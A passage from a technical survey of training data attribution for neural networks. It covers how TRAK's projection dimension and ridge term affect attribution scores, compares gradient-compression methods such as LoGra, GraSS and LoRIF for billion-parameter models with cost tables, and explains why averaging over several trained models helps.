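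This bound requires $k$ to grow with the rank even with a ridge term, so the saving from the effective dimension does not carry over to new queries. The bound is also very loose. With a largest eigenvalue of 100, $\lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it allows leakage of up to 20 between gradients of length 1, whose true similarity cannot exceed 1. In the experiments with 500 held-out test examples, leakage fell quickly as $k$ grew. The theory therefore seems to overstate the leakage for these models, but it does not prove that a $k$ near the effective dimension is enough for unseen queries.

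### Why more dimensions can make the scores worse

In Appendix E of the TRAK paper, Park and colleagues report that the LDS on CIFAR-2 first rose and then fell as $k$ increased. The peak came at a larger $k$ when they averaged over more models, from 10 up to 100. They had expected the rise, because more dimensions preserve inner products better, but that doesn't explain the fall. On CIFAR-10, two separate experiments with 100 models gave an LDS of 0.308 at $k=1{,}000$ and 0.355 at $k=4{,}000$, so 1,000 dimensions were probably too few there.

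The reason for the fall is easiest to see when the queries are the training examples themselves. Without the residuals, their scores form the matrix

$$\Phi(\Phi^\top\Phi)^+\Phi^\top .$$

Once $k$ reaches $n$ and the gradients are independent, this similarity matrix is the identity. Every training example has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with every other example, so the scores contain no information about how training examples affect one another. This happens because the regression has at least as many inputs as examples and can adjust its output on any one example without changing the others. Projection is also exact by this point, but the formula it reproduces is no longer useful.

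The matrix loses information gradually as $k$ approaches $n$. Its diagonal entries, like the leverages, average $k/n$, which is 0.4 for CIFAR-10 with $k=20{,}000$. If a diagonal entry is $h$, the squares of the other entries in its row sum to $h(1-h)$. When all the diagonal entries are equal, this sum is largest at $k=n/2$ and falls to zero at $k=n$.

For a new query, the scores become unstable rather than vanishing. If the projected gradients were pure noise, with independent, normally distributed entries, the squares of a query's $n$ similarities would add up to $k/(n-k-1)$ on average. With 50,000 examples, this is 0.67 at $k=20{,}000$, 9 at $k=45{,}000$ and 49 at $k=49{,}000$. The growth comes from directions in which $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is almost zero, since its inverse is very large there. Real gradients have more structure than noise, but their flattest directions can cause the same kind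 of instability.

A ridge term prevents both problems. With it, the diagonal entries of $\Phi(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I)^{-1}\Phi^\top$ sum to the effective dimension of the projected curvature matrix instead of to $k$, so the matrix does not become the identity when $k$ reaches $n$. Without a ridge term, a small $k$ also limits this sum. Projection can therefore act as regularization, which is how Park and colleagues tentatively explain the fall in the LDS. They compare it to compressed linear regression, where projecting the inputs to fewer dimensions has a known regularizing effect. This may also explain why the peak moves to larger $k$ with more models, because averaging removes some of the noise and each model then needs less regularization.

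Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this interaction in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* by varying $k$ and the ridge term $\lambda$ together. They studied a small network on MNIST, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 and the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and computed the LDS from 50 retrained models. With $k=8{,}192$ and a small $\lambda$, TRAK had a low LDS. Once they tuned $\lambda$, a larger $k$ gave a higher LDS. They concluded that the fall reported by Park and colleagues came from not tuning $\lambda$, which is zero by default in TRAK.

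The result fits the algebra. Wang and colleagues took their datasets from the dattri library, and Hu and colleagues used 5,000 training examples in experiments based on the same library. If Wang and colleagues also used 5,000, then $k=8{,}192$ exceeded the number of training examples on MNIST and CIFAR-2, so $\Phi^\top\Phi$ was not invertible without a ridge term.

The study found similar sensitivity in other methods. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of an influence function that uses an iterative solver. The best settings also differed between models. Taking gradients after 5 passes through the data worked best for the MNIST network but poorly for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2. In some cases more training lowered the LDS, which Wang and colleagues could not explain. Comparisons of attribution methods at their default settings may therefore partly reflect how well those defaults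 suit the benchmark.

### Choosing the ridge term before the dimension

A larger ridge term lowers the effective dimension, so a huge $\lambda$ would make projection almost perfectly faithful, but it would also remove the benefit of the inverse matrix. When $\lambda$ is far larger than every eigenvalue, $(F+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, and the scores become plain gradient products, which predicted the effects of retraining poorly on CIFAR-2.

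Hu and colleagues observed this trade-off in their experiments. The projection error favored large values of $\lambda$, while the LDS was usually highest at an intermediate value. They therefore recommend choosing the two settings in order:

1. Use a large $k$ and a small validation set, try a range of ridge terms, and keep the value $\lambda^*$ with the highest LDS or other measure of usefulness.
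2. Keep $\lambda^*$ fixed and raise $k$ until it reaches $C\,d_{\lambda^*}$, where a constant $C$ between 10 and 100 was enough in their experiments.

If the effective dimension at $\lambda^*$ were 200, the second step would suggest a $k$ between 2,000 and 20,000. This range is too wide to determine $k$ on its own, but it gives a starting point that, unlike one from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, depends on the model and data. Finding the effective dimension requires the eigenvalues of $F$ or of the $n$-by-$n$ table $K$, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Computing them is easy for 5,000 examples but not for the 1.3 million in ImageNet.

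The scale of the random matrix $P$ affects the scores when a ridge term $\lambda I$ is added to $\Phi^\top\Phi$. Without a ridge term, the scale cancels out. Park and colleagues draw the entries of $P$ with a variance of 1, so $\Phi^\top\Phi$ grows roughly in proportion to $k$. Raising $k$ from 512 to 8,192 at the same $\lambda$ therefore makes the ridge term about 16 times weaker relative to $\Phi^\top\Phi$. Dividing $P$ by $\sqrt{k}$, as Hu and colleagues do, removes this effect.

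The first step is expensive if the measure of usefulness is the LDS, because it requires retrained models. Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose $\lambda$ without any retraining. For a query with gradient $g$, they compute

$$\xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1 t_3}},\qquad t_j=g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-j}F\,g,$$

and choose the $\lambda$ at which the average of $\xi$ over a set of queries is closest to 0.5. In their analysis, $F$ is the average of the outer products of the loss gradients.

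$\xi$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how equal the values $\mu_j+\lambda$ are across the directions that matter for the query. It is small when $\lambda$ is tiny, because the values then differ as much as the eigenvalues do, and close to 1 when $\lambda$ is huge, because they are then nearly equal. If the query's squared component in each direction equals the eigenvalue, as it does on average for a training gradient, then for the five eigenvalues in the table above $\xi$ is 0.08 at $\lambda=0.01$, 0.42 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.53 at $\lambda=2$. The rule would therefore give a ridge term between 1 and 2.

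The theory only partly justifies the rule. Wang and colleagues prove that a correlation closely related to the LDS rises as $\lambda$ increases from zero, under assumptions that they acknowledge do not always hold strictly. They also derive a condition under which increasing $\lambda$ further still helps. One side of that condition is $\xi$. Computing the other side requires retrained models, so they replace it with 0.5, a value they chose because it worked in practice. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

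They tested the rule on six combinations of model, data and projection, including a ResNet-9 and a music-generating transformer. The chosen ridge term generally gave a much higher LDS than no ridge term and was often close to the best value, both for influence functions and for TRAK. Setting $\lambda$ to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues of $F$ did not work consistently. The rule could replace the compute-heavy search in the first step of Hu and colleagues' recipe. However, the two studies share several authors and some small benchmarks, so neither is strong independent confirmation of the other.

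Hu and colleagues compare projected scores with unprojected ones, not with the effects of retraining. Their theory shows that projection can safely lose directions with little curvature if the goal is to reproduce the scores for a given ridge term. But they cite work on better inverse Hessian-vector products, which suggests that those directions may be important for predicting the effect of removing training examples. In that case the most predictive ridge term would be small, the effective dimension would be large, and an accurate projection would need many more dimensions.

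## Computing and storing gradients for billion-parameter models

Projecting gradients to thousands of dimensions is easy for a small image classifier, but for a large language model even the random projection matrix is too big to fit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). With 300 million parameters and 1,024 output dimensions, the matrix has 307 billion entries. At four bytes each, they take over 1 TB, while a large GPU has about 80 to 140 GB of memory.

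In half precision (two bytes per number), one gradient of a model with eight billion parameters takes 16 GB, so storing one for each of ten million training examples would take 160 petabytes. Projecting each gradient to 8,192 dimensions reduces the total to about 164 GB, which fits on one disk. Averaging over $M$ models multiplies that total by $M$.

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, point out that computing gradients for a whole training set takes about as much work as one pass of training, which often costs over $1 million for a large language model. To avoid repeating that work for every query, methods for large models use gradient logging, which means computing the projected gradients once, storing them on disk and reading them back for each query. Each of these three steps has its own overhead.

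### Generating the random matrix on the fly

Park and colleagues' TRAK library never stores the entries of the random matrix. A pseudorandom generator produces each entry when a multiplication needs it and regenerates it for any later one. The same seed always gives the same entries, so later queries get the same projection as the training examples. Memory traffic consists only of reading gradients and writing results. They had considered building the matrix one block of output dimensions at a time, which also needs little memory, but the GPU would still have to write every entry to its memory and read it back, and this takes far longer than the arithmetic.

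The code splits each gradient into about 100 blocks, projects them in parallel and adds up the results. The threads working on a block share gradient values and random entries through a small, fast on-chip memory. The code also reuses one set of random entries for every gradient in a batch. Park and colleagues report that this ran more than 200 times faster than their own block-by-block projection code. They also found that using up to 80,000 dimensions didn't much increase the total time to compute and project gradients.

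Projection still takes $k$ multiplications for every parameter, even when the matrix is not stored in memory. According to Choe and colleagues, projection usually takes more computation than backpropagation once $k$ is reasonably large. TRAK's code also needs each example's full gradient before projecting it, so very few examples fit in memory at a time with an eight-billion-parameter model.

### Fast transforms

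Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, reduces the arithmetic with transforms whose running time hardly depends on $k$. A sketch is another word for a random projection. The simplest of the new sketches, AFJL, has four steps:

1. Flip the sign of each gradient entry at random.
2. Apply a Walsh–Hadamard transform, which replaces the entries with sums and differences that each involve all of them.
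3. Multiply each result by a normally distributed random number.
4. Keep the first $k$ results and rescale them.

The transform spreads each gradient entry across all the outputs, so most of the outputs can be safely discarded. For example, a gradient of $(8,0,0,0)$ becomes $(8,8,8,8)$, up to signs and scale, so any entry that is kept carries some information about the original. The transform takes on the order of $d\log d$ operations because it can be computed by repeatedly replacing pairs $(a,b)$ with $(a+b,\,a-b)$.

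Older fast transforms also fetch entries from random places in memory, which is very slow on a TPU. Schioppa's versions shuffle entries only within small factors of the transform. AFFD adds a second transform before the last step, while QK replaces all the steps with a product of small random orthogonal matrices. The table gives measurements on GPT-2, and its last column shows how many dimensions each sketch needed for inner products of projected gradients to reach a correlation of 0.95 with those of full gradients.

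| Sketch | Time on a GPU | Time on a TPU | Peak GPU memory | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FJL, an older fast transform | 123 ms | 8,997 ms | 6.9 GB | 1,024 |
| AFJL | 116 ms | 89 ms | 2.9 GB | 4,096 |
| AFFD | 205 ms | 134 ms | 3.2 GB | 1,024 |
| QK | 82 ms | 64 ms | 1.7 GB | 16,384 |

Reaching a correlation of 0.99 required eight times as many dimensions. For comparison, a dense projection of a single GPT-2 layer to 4,096 dimensions took about 770 ms on the same GPU, which had room for only 128 dimensions at a time.

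Some earlier work saved memory by using the gradients of only one layer, which Schioppa found unreliable. In GPT-2, gradient products from the best layer had a correlation of 0.90 with those of the whole model, while those from the token embeddings had a correlation of 0.16. AFJL reached 0.98 with 8,192 dimensions in total.

Schioppa did not measure the LDS, because that would have required fine-tuning at least 50 models and tuning more settings. The argument for the sketches is that TRAK needs accurate inner products, but these do not guarantee an accurate inverse. It is therefore unknown how much the sketches lower the LDS. Like TRAK's code, the sketches work on the full gradient.

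### Two-sided projection

Choe and colleagues avoid forming the full gradient at all. Their method, LoGra (for low-rank gradient projection), uses the way backpropagation builds the gradient of a linear layer. Such a layer has a weight matrix $W$ and turns the input $x_t$ for each token $t$ into the output $Wx_t$. Backpropagation gives $\delta_t$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient for the weights is then

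$$G=\sum_t \delta_t\,x_t^\top .$$

Each term is an outer product, a table of every entry of $\delta_t$ times every entry of $x_t$. LoGra draws one random matrix $A$ for the inputs and another, $B$, for the backpropagated signals. Multiplying $G$ on both sides gives

$$B^\top G A=\sum_t \left(B^\top\delta_t\right)\left(A^\top x_t\right)^\top ,$$

so it is enough to shorten $x_t$ and $\delta_t$ separately and add up the small outer products.

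For example, take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and a text of two tokens. The first token has $x=(1,2)$ and $\delta=(1,0)$, and the second has $x=(0,1)$ and $\delta=(1,-1)$. Let $A$ be the column $(1,-1)$ and $B$ the column $(1,1)$. The first token gives $1\cdot(-1)=-1$ and the second gives $0\cdot(-1)=0$, for a total of $-1$. Forming the full gradient, with rows $(1,3)$ and $(0,-1)$, and then projecting it also gives $-1$.

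The savings are very large for a layer of realistic size. The table compares dense and two-sided projections for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Both reduce the gradient to 4,096 numbers, which the two-sided projection arranges as a 64 by 64 matrix.

| | Dense | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Random entries | 69 billion | 524,288 |
| Memory at two bytes per entry | 137 GB | 1 MB |
| Multiplications for 1,000 tokens | 85 billion | 0.5 billion |

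Choe and colleagues estimate that the random matrices for a whole eight-billion-parameter model take up about 1 GB with LoGra and 128 TB with a dense projection to about 4,000 dimensions.

The method needs little special code because ordinary automatic differentiation computes the projected gradient. A side branch on each linear layer multiplies the input by $A^\top$, then by a small matrix of zeros, and then by $B$. The zeros leave the network's output unchanged. By the chain rule, the gradient for the small matrix is exactly the projected gradient, $B^\top GA$.

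LoGra treats each layer separately and ignores the curvature between layers. It also needs much more storage than TRAK, because it keeps thousands of numbers per layer rather than thousands for the whole model. For Llama3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text, it took 3.5 TB, or about 3,500 bytes per token, whereas four bytes are enough to store the token itself.

On one A100 GPU, LoGra logged gradients for 4,696 tokens per second, or a billion tokens in about 59 hours. Choe and colleagues compared it with EK-FAC, an influence-function method that approximates each layer's curvature by a product of two small matrices with corrected eigenvalues. EK-FAC doesn't store training gradients, so it has to recompute them for each batch of queries. It scored 12.2 query–training sequence pairs per second, while LoGra scored 79,004, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a speed-up of up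 to 6,500 times.

The figure depends heavily on how many queries are processed together. LoGra reached its top speed with 256 queries per batch, while EK-FAC could fit only four. With four queries each, LoGra was 131 times as fast. Choe and colleagues estimate that running 256 queries with EK-FAC would take 11,300 GPU-hours, which implies about 1.9 million training sequences. At LoGra's reported speeds, scoring all of them takes about 1.3 hours for four queries and 1.7 hours for 256. Almost all of that time is spent reading the stored gradients, so extra queries add little time until a batch is large.

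In tests on two image classifiers and GPT-2, LoGra scored slightly below EK-FAC and clearly above the other methods. Those other methods included TRAK in the image-classifier tests, but every method used only one trained model, so TRAK lost the benefit of averaging across several.

### What separate projections cost in accuracy

Choosing $A$ and $B$ separately gives a less random projection than filling one large matrix, and it needs more dimensions for the same accuracy. Hu and colleagues prove this in their theory of random projection, for a ridge term $\lambda$ and an error $\varepsilon$. An ordinary projection needs a number of dimensions proportional to the effective dimension divided by $\varepsilon^2$. Each side of a two-sided projection must meet a similar requirement on its own, so the total, which is the product of the two sides, grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$.

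Halving the error requires 4 times as many dimensions with an ordinary projection and 16 times as many with a two-sided one. Starting from 4,096 dimensions, the ordinary projection grows to 16,384, while the two-sided one grows from 64 by 64 to 256 by 256, or 65,536. The layer's curvature matrix then has 4.3 billion entries with the two-sided projection, compared with 0.27 billion with the ordinary one.

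Hu and colleagues argue that the extra dimensions are necessary and not the result of a loose proof. However, their theorem assumes that the layer's curvature is itself a product of two factors, one for inputs and one for backpropagated signals. LoGra inverts the projected curvature without that assumption, so the theorem is only a guide to its behavior. Schioppa's measurements support the argument. QK, which also multiplies small random matrices together, needed 16 times as many dimensions as AFFD to reach the same correlation. A two-sided projection takes so little compute that adding dimensions is often practical, but the larger projections are harder to store and invert.

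### Sparse projections and random masks

A sparse projection takes less computation because its random matrix is mostly zeros. In the sparsest version, each gradient entry gets a random sign and is added to one of the $k$ outputs. With $k=2$, the gradient $(3,0,-1,2)$ might send its first and last entries to the first output with signs + and −, giving 1, and its third entry to the second output with a minus sign, also giving 1. This takes one operation per nonzero entry, regardless of $k$. Zeros are common in the gradients of single examples because activation functions such as ReLU set many units to zero for any one input.

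The computation needed to compress a gradient still grows with the number of parameters. *GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) removes that dependence by first discarding most of the gradient. It picks $k'$ entries at random, using the same choice for every example, and applies a sparse projection from $k'$ to $k$ dimensions, so the computation is proportional to $k'$. A variant, the selective mask, instead learns which entries to keep so that gradient products change as little as possible.

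The table shows results for these methods inside TRAK with $k=8{,}192$, for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 and a transformer that generates piano music. GraSS kept 32,768 gradient entries for the ResNet-9 and 524,288 for the transformer. The times cover compression only.

| Compression | ResNet-9: LDS | Time | Music model: LDS | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform | 0.475 | 82 s | 0.401 | 270 s |
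| Sparse projection of all entries | 0.475 | 17 s | 0.386 | 21 s |
| GraSS with a random mask | 0.455 | 0.4 s | 0.341 | 2.7 s |
| Random mask alone | 0.424 | 0.1 s | 0.147 | 0.5 s |

GraSS gives up about 4% of the LDS on the image model for compression that is 200 times faster, and about 15% on the music model for a factor of 100. Sparse projection alone loses almost nothing on either. On a small MNIST network, where a dense matrix still fitted in memory, the fast transform and a dense Gaussian projection had the same LDS of 0.435. That is some reassurance about fast transforms in general, including Schioppa's. (The paper describes the fast transform as the one in TRAK's official code, although Park and colleagues' own account is of a dense matrix generated on the fly.)

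GraSS needs the full gradient, but its relative FactGraSS does not. For each linear layer, FactGraSS works in three steps:

1. Keep $k'$ random entries of the input $x_t$ and $k'$ of the signal $\delta_t$.
2. Add up the outer products of the shortened vectors over all tokens, which gives a $k'$-by-$k'$ part of the gradient.
3. Compress that part to $k$ numbers with a sparse projection.

For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer with $k=4{,}096$ and $k'=128$, the outer products take about 16,000 multiplications per token, compared with about 530,000 for LoGra. However, FactGraSS uses the gradients of only one weight in 1,024. Even so, on GPT-2-small with 4,096 dimensions per layer, FactGraSS had an LDS of 0.236 and LoGra 0.234, and compression took 6 seconds instead of 22. With 256 dimensions, FactGraSS was slightly behind, at 0.113 against 0.119. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues call the success of random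 masks surprising and leave the explanation to future work.

FactGraSS speeds up compression much more than it speeds up the whole job. On Llama-3.1-8B, it compressed 73,811 tokens per second, compared with 26,863 for LoGra, but the throughput of the complete logging run, which includes the model's own computation, rose only from 7,367 to 8,681 tokens per second. For a billion tokens, that is 32 hours instead of 38. Compression took only about 27% of LoGra's time, so even instant compression would have raised the overall speed by at most about 38%.

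### Storing low-rank gradients

FactGraSS needs as much storage as LoGra for the same $k$. *LoRIF* (low-rank influence functions) reduces the storage. It starts from LoGra's two-sided projection, then approximates each small gradient matrix by a sum of $c$ outer products and stores only the vectors that form them. With $c=1$, a 64-by-64 matrix shrinks from 4,096 numbers to 128. A few rounds of power iteration find the vectors and add almost nothing to the time for computing the gradient.

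This changes which projections are affordable. A 256-by-256 matrix stored as one outer product takes 512 numbers, an eighth of what LoGra needs for 64 by 64. But with so many dimensions, the curvature matrix no longer fits in memory. LoRIF therefore finds only the $r$ directions in which the layer's curvature is largest, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$ and unit vectors $v_j$, and treats the rest as zero. The influence of a training gradient $g$ on a query gradient $g'$ becomes

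$$\frac1\lambda\left[g^\top g'-\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda}\,(v_j^\top g)(v_j^\top g')\right].$$

This is a plain gradient product with most of the contribution from the steepest directions removed. It requires storing $r$ vectors of length $k$ instead of a $k$-by-$k$ matrix.

One outer product is a crude approximation of a projected gradient, capturing only 30% to 38% of its squared length in GPT-2-small, depending on the type of layer. This has a correspondingly large effect on the LDS. The table lists the factor by which the projection shortens each side of a layer.

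| Reduction of each side | Directions $r$ | Form of storage | Size of store | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,384 | Full matrix | 2,298 GiB | 0.388 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 32 outer products | 511 GiB | 0.343 |
| 4 | 4,096 | Full matrix | 2,298 GiB | 0.353 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 1 outer product | 17 GiB | 0.207 |
| 16 | 2,048 | Full matrix | 144 GiB | 0.208 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1 outer product | 4 GiB | 0.139 |

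For a given projection size, storing each projected gradient as a single outer product instead of in full lowers the LDS by 33% to 41%. But outer products take so little space that LoRIF can use a larger projection, and it can then match LoGra's LDS with 17 GiB of storage instead of 144 GiB. The saving shrinks at higher LDS, where LoRIF needs 32 outer products and nearly as much storage as LoGra.

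These sizes also leave out the vectors $v_j$, because their size does not grow with the number of training examples. The full matrices in the first row hold about 5.3 million numbers per example. If every layer uses $r=4{,}096$, the vectors for the same projection hold about 22 billion numbers, which take 43 GB at two bytes each, more than the 17 GiB of stored gradients. The real saving with only 233,000 training sequences is therefore well below the reported one, though the vectors would add little to the total for a set of many millions.

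For larger models, *LoRIF* reports a tail-patch score instead of the LDS. This score measures how much the probability of the query's text rises after one training step on the top-ranked examples. For OLMo-3-7B and 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, LoRIF with LoGra's projection reduced storage from 1,639 to 81 GiB and lowered the score from 0.55% to 0.50%. With a larger projection, it raised the score to 0.99% and still used only 647 GiB. The score covers only the top of the ranking and a single training step, so these results are weaker evidence about retraining than an LDS would be.

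### Comparing the costs of building, holding and querying

Most of these methods have public code. Park and colleagues maintain the trak library. Choe and colleagues released LogIX, which attaches hooks to ordinary PyTorch training code and so works with the tools that split large models across GPUs. GraSS and LoRIF also have public code, and the dattri library includes the version of TRAK used in the GraSS experiments. Schioppa provides code for the sketches in JAX, which runs on TPUs. LoRIF's released code sets the ridge term differently from the paper's experiments, so its default scores will differ somewhat from the paper's.

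Nearly all of the performance figures come from the teams that designed the methods, including TRAK's 200-fold speed-up, LoGra's 6,500-fold speed-up, Schioppa's timings, and the results for GraSS, FactGraSS and LoRIF. Other teams also measured TRAK and LoGra. Choe and colleagues compared TRAK with LoGra, and the GraSS team ran TRAK with several kinds of compression. The GraSS and LoRIF teams both measured LoGra as the baseline they wanted to beat, but their results confirm that it runs on models with billions of parameters and that its LDS rises with more dimensions.

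As the table shows, building the store for the larger models takes days, while a batch of queries takes minutes to a couple of hours. Every method still needs a pass over the training data, so a smaller store mainly saves disk space and query time. For OLMo-3-7B, the higher-quality version of LoRIF takes four hours longer to build than LoGra, and its faster queries make up the difference only after about 46 batches of 1,000. Keeping a store is cheap compared with building it. At the cloud prices that Choe and colleagues quote, LoGra's 59 hours of logging cost about $240, and storing the resulting 3.5 TB costs about $77 a month.

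The GPT-2-small rows are for 233,000 training sequences and 487 queries. The Llama rows are for a billion tokens, and any query times listed for them are for 256 queries. The last four rows are for 1,000 queries. Choe and colleagues used an A100 GPU, and the other teams used a faster H200, or two for computing Apertus-70B's gradients. The hours for the Llama models are calculated from the reported speeds.

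| Model | Method | Building | Holding | Querying | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | EK-FAC, LDS 0.394 | 7 hours | 2 GiB | 20 hours | *LoRIF* |
| GPT-2-small | LoGra, LDS 0.312 | 37 minutes | 575 GiB | 211 s | *LoRIF* |
| GPT-2-small | LoRIF, LDS 0.343 | 6 hours | 511 GiB | 287 s | *LoRIF* |
| GPT-2-small | LoGra, LDS 0.214 | 19 minutes | 144 GiB | 56 s | *LoRIF* |
| GPT-2-small | LoRIF, LDS 0.207 | 48 minutes | 17 GiB | 26 s | *LoRIF* |
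| Llama3-8B | LoGra | 59 hours | 3.5 TB | 1.7 hours | Choe and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoGra | 38 hours | Not reported | Not reported | Hu, Melkonian and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | FactGraSS | 32 hours | Same as LoGra for equal $k$ | Not reported | Hu, Melkonian and colleagues |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra | 68 hours | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | *LoRIF* |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, larger projection | 72 hours | 647 GiB | 470 s | *LoRIF* |
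| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 180 hours | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | *LoRIF* |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, larger projection | 200 hours | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | *LoRIF* |

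## Averaging over models and checkpoints

TRAK's fourth step computes scores from several trained models and averages them. On CIFAR-2, the scores from one model have an LDS of 0.096, while an ensemble of 100 models reaches 0.516. Because averaging also multiplies the compute required, much of the later work is about getting the same benefit with fewer training runs.

### Why one model is not enough

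Part of a network's output depends on its random seed, and no training example explains that part. A score computed from one network also depends on the seed, because it uses that network's gradients and probabilities. TRAK adds more noise by drawing a new projection matrix for each model.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often this noise hides the real effect of removing an example. They trained a small convolutional network on either 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 images, few enough that they could leave out each one in turn. For each training set they kept 50 models, the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs. They tested whether the average effect on each test image differed from zero. The table gives the average p-value over all pairs of training and test images, where a value below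 0.05 usually counts as significant.

| Training set | Runs differ in initial weights | Runs differ in batch order |
|---|---|---|
| 150 digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | 0.692 | 0.487 |

The initial weights cause more noise than the order of the data. Larger architectures were also noisier. For a vision transformer on the digits, the average p-value was 0.786 even when only the batch order varied. A minority of pairs showed a consistent effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs. Their training sets were tiny, but noise is also a problem on the full CIFAR-10 training set, where Vary and colleagues found that seeds caused more variance than the choice of a random half of the data.

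Averaging removes noise but not bias. On the digits, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores of influence functions and two kinds of gradient product over the 50 models, and none of the averages correlated with the average effect of retraining. One method, which divides each gradient by its length, had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the real effects. Its scores were far more stable than the effects they were meant to estimate, so stable scores are not necessarily accurate. The study did not include TRAK.

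An average also hides changes in the spread of outputs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, predict how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. They find training examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean. *f-INE* (2025) treats influence as a hypothesis test, comparing the distribution of gradient products between a test example and the training set with the same distribution after one training example is removed.

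### The ensemble formula

Park and colleagues train $M$ models, each on its own random subset of the training set. For model $m$, let $\phi_m(z)$ and $\phi_{m,i}$ be the projected gradients of the query and of training example $i$, and let $p_{m,i}$ be the model's probability for that example's correct label. The matrix $\Phi_m$ holds all the projected training gradients, and $G_m=\Phi_m^\top\Phi_m$ is the matrix that TRAK inverts. The ensemble's score for example $i$ is

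$$\tau_M(z)_i=\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_m(z)^\top G_m^{-1}\phi_{m,i}\right)\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(1-p_{m,i})\right).$$

A training example's score is its average similarity to the query multiplied by its average residual, with each average taken over models. Computing each model's scores in full and averaging those instead lowered the LDS on CIFAR-2 from 0.499 to 0.416.

Park and colleagues say they average the two factors separately mainly for numerical stability. A small example suggests why this helps. Suppose a training example has a similarity of 0.4 and a residual of 0.01 under one model, and a similarity of 0.2 and a residual of 0.41 under another. The separate averages are 0.3 and 0.21, which multiply to 0.063. Averaging the full scores, 0.004 and 0.082, gives 0.043, and 95% of that comes from the second model.

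Training on subsets makes such differences common, because a model's residuals are usually larger on examples it has not seen. If whole scores were averaged, models that never trained on an example would often have the most weight in its score. Averaging the residuals separately also helps with examples that a network fits almost perfectly, whose influence TRAK tends to underestimate. If the probability of the correct label is 0.99 in models that saw the example and 0.6 in those that did not, the average residual is about 0.2 instead of 0.01.

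TRAK has to compute the inverse matrix separately for each model. The gradients cannot be averaged across models, because a parameter in one network has no counterpart in a network trained from another seed. Park and colleagues tried averaging the models' kernels instead, but when they used features extracted from the averaged kernel in TRAK's formula, the LDS on CIFAR-2 fell from 0.499 to 0.120. They conclude that an ensemble of kernel models approximates the network better than a single kernel.

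The drop may also be due to the averaged kernel's higher rank. Each projected kernel in this experiment has a rank of at most 2,000, but the average of many such kernels can have a rank as high as 10,000, the number of training images. TRAK's formula becomes uninformative or unstable at full rank unless it includes a ridge term, so the averaged kernel might have done better with one.

### Training each model on a random subset

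Subsets are used because leave-one-out influence depends on which other examples are present. Suppose a query's output is higher by 1 whenever at least one of two identical images is in the training set. In the full set, each image has zero influence. In a random half of the data, the other copy is missing about half the time, so each image has an average influence of ½. The two influences add up to 1, which is the effect of removing both images.

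Park and colleagues connect this average to the empirical influence of Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, which compares models whose random subsets $S'$ contain example $i$ with models whose subsets do not:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(z;\theta^*(S'))\mid z_i\in S'\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[f(z;\theta^*(S'))\mid z_i\notin S'\right].$$

If subsets of a given size behave like subsets with one more example, this difference equals

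$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(z;\theta^*(S'\cup\{z_i\}))-f(z;\theta^*(S'))\right],$$

the leave-one-out influence averaged over subsets. Datamodels can be seen as a regularized estimate of the same quantity. Since the LDS rewards scores that resemble datamodels, averaging TRAK's single-model estimates over subsets should raise it.

Random halves help only when there are few duplicates. If ten images are identical, a random half excludes all nine copies of a given image about once in 500 draws. Each image then has an average influence of 0.002, and the ten influences add up to 0.02 instead of 1.

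TRAK also follows this derivation only loosely. Under the derivation, a model can provide leave-one-out estimates only for examples in its own training subset. Park and colleagues found marginally better results when every model contributed to the scores of all $n$ examples, and their algorithm builds $\Phi_m$ from the whole training set. The inverse matrix therefore includes the curvature of both copies of a duplicated image even when the model trained on only one. The subset affects the scores through the trained parameters, which determine the gradients and residuals. The ablations in the TRAK paper do not include an ensemble trained on the full data, so they don't show how much training on subsets improves the results.

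On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues tested whether scores from models trained on half of the data could also predict the outputs of models trained on 75% of it. The scores still predicted these outputs well, with some loss of correlation, and the queries with a high LDS were largely the same.

### Setting small scores to zero

The fifth step, soft-thresholding, uses a cutoff $t$. It sets every score between $-t$ and $t$ to zero and moves the others towards zero by $t$. With a cutoff of 0.1, the scores 0.9, 0.3, −0.05 and −0.4 become 0.8, 0.2, 0 and −0.3. This step is based on the assumption that each output depends on few training examples, as Ilyas and colleagues found for datamodels, in which case most of the small scores would be noise.

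Small errors matter because the LDS adds up thousands of scores. If each of 50,000 scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.001, the total error over a random half of the data varies by about 0.11 across subsets. Including or leaving out an important example with a score of about 0.2 causes about as much variation.

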